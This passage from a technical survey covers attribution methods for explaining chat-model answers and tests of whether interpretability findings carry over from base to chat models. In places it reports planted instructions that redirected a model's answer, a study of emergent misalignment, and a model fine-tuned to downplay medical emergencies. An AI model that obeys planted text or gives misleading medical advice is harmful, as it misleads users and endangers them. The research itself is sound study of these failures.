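which is the log-odds of opening with a word from the first set against one from the second. The obvious weakness is that "I" also begins "I'd be happy to help".

A longer target is more specific but misses refusals that are worded differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and this proxy covered about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses. Even so, its AUROC was 0.764, meaning a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. Before explaining such a score, an evaluator should check that it separates the model's refusals from its answers on the prompts being studied.

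### A yes/no decision

A yes/no question resembles the classifier case, with "Yes" as target, "No" as foil, and the logit difference at the first token as the score, but a chat model may not begin with either word. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer. On survey questions, the two differed 66% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version, partly because the models opened with words such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Those models are old, and the larger ones already did much better, but checking for this mismatch takes only one generation per prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to perturbed questions.

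One remedy is to start the model's answer for it, with words such as "The answer is", so that the next token has to be the decision. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) found that this raised first-token accuracy by 6.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.3 for Phi-4-14B. But the added words change the input, so the attribution explains a slightly different system from the one users talk to. The other remedy is to let the model answer freely, find where it writes "yes" or "no", and contrast the two words at that position, keeping all the preceding text fixed.

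Holding the model's earlier text fixed and explaining only the final answer works well after a short preamble. But if the model first writes three paragraphs of reasoning that end in "so the claim is false", the final "no" follows from that text, and the explanation will give the user's words almost no credit. The evaluator then has to either explain the output from an earlier point in the reasoning, where the answer was still open, or treat the reasoning as part of what needs explaining.

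## Choosing a method for scoring input tokens

Once an evaluator has fixed the output and the eligible inputs, their access to the model rules out many methods. Some chat models return only text. Others also return token probabilities, and a model running on the evaluator's own machine gives access to its weights, activations and gradients too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that token probabilities are easy to get from a local model, but not from a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

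Compute is the other constraint. A call is one run of the model over a prompt and its answer. The examples here are a 20-word prompt and a 2,000-word prompt of 100 sentences, assuming one token per word.

### With text output only

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling still work here because they only compare outputs. Without probabilities, the evaluator has to generate many answers to each altered prompt and count how often the original answer comes back. With 100 answers per version, a frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of 0.07, so an effect of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from noise. Even at that precision, occlusion takes 2,100 generations for the short prompt and 200,100 for the long one.

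Counting how often an answer appears across runs works for short answers such as "yes". A three-paragraph answer almost never recurs, so the evaluator must sort answers into categories or measure their similarity, and the attribution then explains that measure. Huang and colleagues instead asked the model to state its confidence, which takes one generation per version of the input but uses more generated text in place of a probability.

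### With token probabilities

If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can run the model on the damaged prompt followed by the original answer and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The interface must report probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, not only for newly generated tokens, because the model may generate a different answer from the damaged prompt.

Occlusion takes 21 model calls for a 20-token prompt and 2,001 for a 2,000-token prompt. LIME needs at least as many perturbed copies of the prompt as it has coefficients to fit, unless a penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero. A chat prompt with half its words missing also hardly resembles anything a user would send. Exact Shapley values need about a million calls for the short prompt and about $10^{602}$ for the long one. Estimating them by averaging over 100 random token orders takes roughly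 1,900 and 200,000 calls.

Deleting whole sentences takes fewer model calls (101 for the long prompt) and leaves readable text. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate these leave-one-out scores with less compute, including computing them on a smaller proxy model, but smaller proxies were less faithful to the target model's own scores.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, combine sentence deletion with a linear fit like LIME's. Their method has five steps:

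1. Split the context into sentences, leaving the question and the answer intact.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower bound and so suits a linear model better than $p$ does.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences are present, using Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets small ones to exactly zero.
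5. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

With $v_i$ for the string of ones and zeros that records subset $i$ and $g(v_i)$ for the value from step 3, the fit is

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty makes sense because most statements depend on few sentences. In news articles and question-answering passages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing a sentence rarely changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. Lasso can therefore work with fewer subsets than there are sentences. In one example, they used 32 calls for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99.

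### Four sentences, worked through

Suppose a chat model receives this context: (1) The museum opened in 1911. (2) Its architect was Ada Brandt. (3) Brandt was born in Lund. (4) The café is closed on Mondays. When asked where the museum's architect was born, the model answers "Lund". The probabilities below are invented, and the eight subsets are balanced instead of random to keep the arithmetic simple.

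| Sentences kept | Probability of "Lund" | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 1, 2 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 1, 3 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 1, 4 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 2, 3 | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| 2, 4 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 3, 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.01 | −4.60 |

In a balanced set, a sentence's weight before the penalty is the average of the last column when the sentence is present minus the average when it is absent. The four sentences have weights of 0.14, 1.58, 5.78 and 0.04. In this example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ lowers each weight by 0.20, but not below zero, so the final scores are 0, 1.38, 5.58 and 0. The birthplace matters most, the architect's name also helps, and the other two sentences score zero.

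The linear model does not, however, capture the interaction between sentences 2 and 3. Sentence 2 adds about 2.5 when sentence 3 is present and only 0.7 when it is absent, and its weight averages the two cases. An evaluator can find out how much this matters by checking the linear model's predictions on subsets that were not used to fit it.

Fitting scores to many subsets of the context has an advantage over deleting one part at a time when information is repeated. If two sentences both gave the birthplace, leave-one-out would score both near zero, as occlusion does with "superb, wonderful", whereas a ContextCite-style fit would give each about half the credit.

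### How ContextCite performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their own method on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. They measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell after they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured the rank correlation between the effects of random deletions predicted from the scores and the actual effects.

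With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and sentence similarity on every dataset and both models. The paper reports the main comparison in charts, without numerical margins. When only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition finds the most damaging sentence, so the results for removing three and five sentences are more informative. Both measures also use the kind of deletion ContextCite was fitted to, which gives it an advantage over attention and gradients.

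Testing a method on answers whose cause is known gives firmer evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context that changed the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

A high score means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model bases its answer on a misreading of a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the answer, and no sentence should score highly if the model answers from memory.

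### Averaging over replacements

Deletion tests the model on a prompt with a gap in it. Shilpika and colleagues instead average over all the tokens that could have filled the position. For a response $r$ and a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_u P(u \mid p_{-\mu})\, P(r \mid p_{\mu \to u})}$$

Here $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $p_{-\mu}$ is the rest of the prompt, and $p_{\mu \to u}$ is the prompt with $u$ in that position. Language models only predict forwards, so $P(u \mid p_{-\mu})$ is calculated with Bayes' rule. It is the probability of $u$ given the earlier tokens, times the probability of the later tokens given the earlier tokens and $u$, scaled so that the values for all $u$ sum to one. For example, if the response has a probability of 0.8 with the real token and 0.2 with its only plausible rival, and the rest of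 the prompt makes the two equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the score is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the rest of the prompt made the real token almost certain, its score would be near zero however much the response relied on it.

The score can also be negative, which means that the model would have assigned its response a higher probability with a different token in that position. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to a question that followed the label "Passage:", and the second half of that label had a negative score. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence:", the answer became more coherent.

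This method needs one call for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, the short prompt takes 2.6 million calls and the long one 256 million. Summing over only the most probable replacements would reduce the number of calls, but Shilpika and colleagues leave that to future work.

In May 2026, the score's developers compared it with LIME, occlusion, two gradient methods and ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives. They used seven prompts, four faithfulness measures including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Two of the models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, are not instruction-tuned. The developers report that their method usually beat the others or came close, and they show the results in charts without an overall margin. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods, particularly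 when the developers of one method ran the comparison.

### With weights and gradients

Gradient methods need about the same number of passes through the model for any prompt length, although each pass is slower on a long prompt. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients with 20 steps takes 20 of each. Gradient methods work on chat models because any output token's score has a gradient, but the problems with baselines, confident predictions and expert routing described earlier still apply.

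Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, with each layer dividing what it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey note that in simple networks without bias terms, one version of this method equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Attention layers complicate the division because they contain a softmax. Each softmax output depends on all the attention scores and stays above zero even when those scores are zero.

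Decomposition methods hold parts of the network fixed so that the rest becomes easy to divide up. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this in a forward pass. At each position, a transformer keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that successive layers update. DePass splits every hidden state into one component per input token:

1. Run the model normally and save its attention weights, normalisation factors and neuron activations.
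2. At the first layer, assign each position's hidden state entirely to the token at that position.
3. In each attention layer, move every component between positions using the saved attention weights.
4. For each neuron, measure how strongly each component matches the pattern that the neuron responds to, and divide the neuron's saved output among the components using a softmax over those matches.
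5. At the end, multiply each component by the output vector of the token under study. The results add up exactly to that token's logit.

Step 4 gives some credit even to components with no match, a choice that affects the scores. For example, if one component's match is 2 and two others are 0, the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With one match of 2 and 1,999 matches of 0, the first share falls to 0.004, so a word in a long prompt needs a much stronger match to stand out. DePass also takes the attention weights as given, so a word gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere.

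Hong and colleagues tested their method, DePass, on Llama-2-13b-chat. It beat gradient and attention baselines on comprehensiveness, while sufficiency was similar across methods and slightly better for attention. They also used it to find and mask the words behind a false claim in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a misleading statement cut accuracy on one set of facts from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking the words DePass picked raised it to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% for an earlier masking method. Across six chat models and two datasets, DePass did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and both losses were on Qwen2 models.

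In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) carry the target token's output vector back through the frozen network, then multiply the result by each input token's embedding. By default, LTP splits the credit in attention layers equally between the content a head moved and the attention weights that selected it. The method needs one forward and one backward pass. In their timings on passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452. LTP explains the target token's logit, so it can miss words that raised the token's probability by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

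### A comparison on one chat model

Jantsch and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and tracked the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The score in the table is the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first, so higher is better.

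| Method | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP performed best on all three datasets in its developers' own test. Its lead over mean attention was small on questions about a passage and large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. DePass did worse than random on the reviews, a weakness that its developers' tests on shorter prompts had not shown. Plain gradients were no better than random on two of the datasets. They describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, and setting an embedding to zero is a larger change.

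The strong result for mean attention bears on an old dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. As Shilpika and colleagues summarise it, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights could give similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

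Someone evaluating a chat model only needs to know whether the attention weights rank the inputs well, which depends on the model and on how one combines the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout, which chains the weights from layer to layer, did much worse than the plain average in the table. Averaged attention takes a single forward pass, so it is a reasonable way to choose which passages to test first, provided the evaluator confirms the ranking by deleting passages from the same model's input.

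### Following influence through the answer

Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE, the attribution graph described in the previous section, for answers that contain written reasoning. It can be built on any of the methods above that can score a single prediction. To reduce computation, they score whole sentences instead of tokens, and they add up the results when explaining several generated sentences.

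When deletion is the base method, a single call with one sentence removed re-scores all the text after that sentence, so the long prompt with a ten-sentence answer takes about 110 calls. Integrated Gradients has to explain each generated token separately, so a 200-token answer at 20 steps per token takes 4,000 forward and backward passes.

The 40% average gain mentioned earlier is on a measure of coverage for mathematics problems. This measure rewards scores that are spread evenly over the sentences needed for the solution. It is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it assumes the model used all of those sentences. On deletion tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, using 500 examples from each of two datasets, CAGE improved on the same base methods without the graph by 11% on average. The average deletion-test gain on mathematics problems was 16%.

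CAGE scored best in all of these deletion tests, but the margin varied. On a multi-step question-answering dataset with Qwen 3 8B and sentence deletion as the base, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). With Integrated Gradients as the base on a fact-retrieval dataset, it fell only from 0.210 to 0.202. Walker and Ewetz were testing their own method, did not specify whether the models were instruction-tuned, and left out ContextCite and similar methods.

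The same experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. For Qwen 3 8B on mathematics problems, without the graph, sentence deletion and Integrated Gradients scored nearly the same on the deletion test, at 0.195 and 0.204. On coverage, where higher is better, sentence deletion scored 0.230 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.582.

Scaling the scores to sum to one keeps CAGE stable. Without scaling, scores grew as they passed through the graph until one sentence's score was far larger than the rest. But scaling also gives the prompt full credit for every sentence, even one based mostly on what the model learned in training. ContextCite's weights can all be close to zero in that case.

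### A theorem about complete and linear methods

People often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on such predictions for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the Shapley-based method of Lundberg and Lee, have both properties.

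An example with one feature, $x$, shows the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $4x$ up to 0.5 and $3 - 2x$ beyond it. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, and the score doesn't reflect this difference.

The theorem treats the user as someone choosing between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. For any rule based only on the scores,

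$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality. The result requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently far from the input. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

This is a worst-case result over a whole class of models, so Integrated Gradients could still be informative about a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on networks trained on tabular and image data, though not text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images.

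The theorem also assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, but a word that can only be kept or deleted has two. Similar errors still occur with deletion. In the review example, the Shapley value of "bad" was zero, although deleting the word changed the probability by 0.40. The theorem is more relevant to replacing a word, since a vocabulary contains thousands of possible replacements. For example, the score of "black" in a prompt is poor evidence of how the output would change if "white" replaced it.

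Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients remain reliable for small enough changes. This helps little with text, because replacing one word with another is never an arbitrarily small change. They also recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary, which works well for text. Measuring the effect of one deletion takes two calls to the model. ContextCite also fits its scores to direct queries, and it does not require the scores to be complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

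*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers it unsurprising that linear scores fail on highly non-linear models. It separately proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups. These results are another reason to score phrases or sentences when words work together, as in "not bad".

### Matching the method to the question

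The figures below give the number of passes needed for the short and the long prompt. Where there is only one figure, the number of passes does not depend on the prompt's length.

| Method | Access | Cost | Known weakness | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Token probabilities, or text with repeated sampling | 21 / 2,001 calls; 101 for the long prompt by sentence | Misses evidence that appears twice | What happens if this word or sentence goes? |
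| LIME | As for occlusion | At least 21 / 2,001 calls without a sparsity penalty | Relies on badly damaged prompts | Which words matter when others are missing too? |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | As for occlusion | About 1,900 / 200,000 calls | Does not predict single deletions | How should credit be shared among words? |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | Little use for one sentence / 32 calls or more | Averages over interactions | Which sentences in a document led to this statement? |
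| Probabilistic attribution | Token probabilities | 2.6 million / 256 million calls | Near zero for predictable words | Did this word matter, compared with others that would fit? |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | Weights and gradients | 20 forward and backward passes | Depends on the baseline | Which tokens should a deletion test try first? |
| Mean attention | Attention weights | 1 forward pass | Reliable on some models only | Which passages should a deletion test try first? |
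| DePass | Weights and activations | 1 normal and 1 decomposed pass, much slower on long prompts | Takes attention as given | Which words supplied the content of an internal state? |
| Relevance propagation, LTP | Weights and activations | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | LTP misses the suppression of rival tokens | Which words raised this token's logit? |
| CAGE with sentence deletion, ten-sentence answer | Token probabilities | About 11 / 110 calls | Always gives the prompt full credit | Which parts of the prompt lie behind a conclusion reached in steps? |

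## Whether probes, circuits and features carry over from base to chat models

Token scores relate a model's output to its input without describing the computation in between. Researchers who study a network's internals try to describe that computation, and they have often worked on base models. Before using a finding from a base model to explain a chat model's answer, an evaluator has to know whether the finding still holds after instruction tuning.

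### Four kinds of finding and how to test them

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the network's hidden states. In one common version, a researcher subtracts the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as a "truthfulness direction". An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the hidden states, or subtract it, and check whether the model's answers change.

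Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes accordingly. A later section covers the use of patching to score free-text explanations.

A circuit is a set of components, typically attention heads and the connections between them, that together perform a task. Attention heads are the units in each layer that move information between token positions. Researchers test a circuit by ablation, replacing the heads' outputs with zero or with their average and measuring the effect on behavior.

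A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a common form:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature, with its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and test the label by adding or removing the feature's direction and seeing how the output changes.

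### The same heads before and after tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict what the models have memorised. One prompt is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with either the prompt's answer or the memorised one.

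When a prompt made a false claim that contradicted memorised knowledge, base models followed the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases and chat models in 22% to 37%, even though chat training teaches models to follow the user. This shift towards memorised knowledge almost disappeared when the prompt expanded the false claim into a coherent passage, which every model followed at least 88% of the time.

To find the heads behind the choice, Pandere and colleagues used a contrastive score, which measures how a small change in a head's output would change the difference between the logits of the prompt's answer (the target) and the memorised answer (the foil). They then compared the top ten heads in each version by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12 = 0.67.

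The overlap was 0.67 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen and Gemma. A second method, which measures how strongly each head's output favours either answer, gave 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Random sets of ten heads would rarely exceed 0.05. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as the same set of heads and anything below 0.3 as a new one, so Qwen's 0.60 is borderline. The connections changed more, with an overlap among the 50 strongest of 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma.

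The ablation experiment is more persuasive than the overlaps. The table shows how often each model followed the prompt, and how far that rate fell when the five strongest prompt-following heads were suppressed. The last column is the fall divided by the starting rate.

| Model | Starting rate | Fall | Share of the rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | 0.31 | 46% |
| Llama, chat | 0.263 | 0.10 | 38% |
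| Qwen, base | 0.645 | 0.41 | 64% |
| Qwen, chat | 0.220 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | 0.83 | 95% |
| Gemma, chat | 0.369 | 0.34 | 92% |

The rate fell much less in the chat models, but mostly because it started lower. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 0.03 or less on average. The heads that favour memorised answers had weaker effects, and in Llama their effects were not clearly larger than those of random heads.

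Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "gates" the circuit, giving the same heads different weights, rather than rewiring it. The evidence that the heads stay the same is good, but it is less clear that the study has found what changed. Its index of each head's role, which runs from −1 for memory to +1 for context, moved by an average of −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma, while behavior moved by 41 to 50 percentage points. The index is also a ratio, so it stays the same if a head's whole output doubles, which is the sort of change "gating" suggests.

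They also infer that steering, pruning and probing tools calibrated on base models should transfer directly to the chat versions, but they did not test this by moving a tool from one model to the other. They gave both versions identical plain text with no chat template, so the chat models were continuing text like base models, and the study does not cover the setting in which people use them. They also kept only facts with one-token answers, and 61% to 70% of these facts were about athletes and their sports.

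### Differences that depend on the input

The missing template matters because base and chat models can look alike on one kind of text and differ on another. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states at each layer, then checked how many of these neighbours the two models shared. Corresponding layers agreed well at all depths on web text, but much less in the later layers on prompts from an instruction-following benchmark.

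This result comes from a single pair of models, and similar neighbours do not prove a similar mechanism. Still, the knowledge-conflict heads are also in the upper half of the network, and Pandere and colleagues tested them only on plain text. A comparison on web text alone could easily miss a change that matters to users.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence for the same conclusion. It compared LLaMA with its tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Tuning had little effect on average attention over plain sentences. But when a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" came before the sentence, attention over the sentence itself shifted more in the deeper layers of the tuned models than in those of LLaMA. A prefix of five random words did not have this effect.

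How a prompt presents a task also affects which attention heads matter. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either worked examples or a written instruction. For each format, they found the 20 heads that contributed most to the right answer. The two formats shared only seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models (Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11).

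Researchers often give base models worked examples because base models follow instructions poorly, whereas chat users mostly make requests without examples. A circuit found with examples in a base model may therefore not be the one a chat model uses to answer a request, even if tuning left that circuit intact. Tuning also changed the instruction heads. In the base models they were, on average, several layers deeper than the heads for worked examples, while in the chat models the two groups were at nearly the same depth.

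Davidson and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the instruction heads into a single vector and added it to prompts that contained no instruction. In the best models this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Vectors from chat models worked nearly as well in three of the base models, but in the Llama-3.2 base models they had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Vectors built from irrelevant heads gave no improvement.

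### Moving probes from base to chat

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested several kinds of finding on the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first used patching to locate factual knowledge. While the model judged a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", they copied in hidden states from a true one, "The city of Paris is in France", one position and layer at a time. The resulting maps for Llama's base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because they set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. Some individual positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

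They then patched hidden states from one version into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but states from the chat model often failed in the base model. They interpret this to mean that the chat model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones.

The truthfulness direction was very similar in the base and chat models and could steer either. The refusal direction, computed from the difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, was not very similar. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had limited effect in the chat model. This may be because a base model seldom refuses, so the difference between its hidden states reflects the topic of a request more than any decision to decline it.

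Transfer was easier from base to chat for facts, but from chat to base for refusal, so transfer in one direction is weak evidence of transfer in the other. Using a base-model probe to explain a chat model requires evidence of transfer from base to chat. For refusal, it is safer to fit the probe on the chat model.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so researchers have reason to reuse them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one with 2.1 million features that was trained on the GPT-4o base model and then applied to chat conversations in the tuned versions.

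The usual check is to replace the chat model's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, reports that autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model when tested on answers from the 9-billion-parameter chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, on web text, reconstruction added 0.863 to the loss of the 2-billion-parameter base model and 0.886 to that of the chat model. The autoencoder carried over well from one model to the other but lost a lot of information in both. If the loss uses natural logarithms, an increase of 0.863 multiplies the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, by about 2.4.

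Transfer also varies with layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested the diffusion language model Dream-7B on instructions and found that autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well to the chat model at five of the six layers it compared. At the deepest, layer 27, the base-trained autoencoder did noticeably worse than the chat-trained one.

An average over tokens is also a poor test of whether an autoencoder captures the features an evaluator may care about most. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have less effect on next-token prediction. If so, an autoencoder could lack a feature for recognising harmful requests and still have an excellent average score.

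### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and chat models together. For each input it computes one set of feature values $f_j$, and each feature has two directions, one per model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

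Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that features with a zero-length base direction often were not created by tuning. This happens because the original training penalty, $\sum_j f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, produces such features in two other ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's hidden state and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. For a true contribution $a$, training finds the estimate $c$ that minimises $(a - c)^2 + 0.5c$, which is $a - 0.25$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.25. The estimated contribution is therefore 0.75 for the chat model and zero for the base model, although both models represent the concept.

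Minder and colleagues call the second problem decoupling. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2f$. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together incurs the same penalty, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature's chat direction, suitably scaled, accounted for the base model's hidden states. Most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only in Gemma 2 2B failed this check. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits how many features can be active but does not penalise their size. Training therefore no longer pushes features to shrink, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only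 features passed the check.

Minder and colleagues also tested the features by adding them to the base model's hidden states, running these through the remaining layers of the chat model, and comparing the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of the answer, the half of the selected BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the same ranking did not identify the features that closed more of the gap.

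Some features are quite specific. One responded to a remark about disliking French people but not to a request for bomb-making instructions, so the model seems to have separate features for different reasons to refuse. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Replacing the base model's hidden states with the chat model's at only those positions did at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. An autoencoder trained on ordinary documents has probably seen few template tokens, and a comparison on plain text leaves them out.

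Over full answers, the part of the chat model's hidden states that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected behavior at least as much as the part it captured. The crosscoder also cannot show whether a chat-only feature is new or is an old one that now responds to different inputs.

### Explaining a change with both checkpoints

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (February 2026) argue that an explanation of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) cannot show what fine-tuning did, because anything it finds may have been there before. They say that comparing two separate explanations is only a first step, and that the explanation should concern the change itself, with evidence that this particular training caused it and an intervention that reverses it.

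Their main example is a small Qwen2.5 chat model that they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Afterwards it recommended urgent care significantly less often in response to descriptions of emergencies. A control model fine-tuned the same way on correct advice showed no significant change.

For one prompt, Integrated Gradients on the fine-tuned model alone gave the highest score to "headache". Subtracting the original model's scores showed that the score for "mild" had increased the most, in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning. This is consistent with the model having learned to play down symptoms. However, the comparison subtracts one attribution from another, and both depend on baselines. Ciaperoni and colleagues call it mainly correlational.

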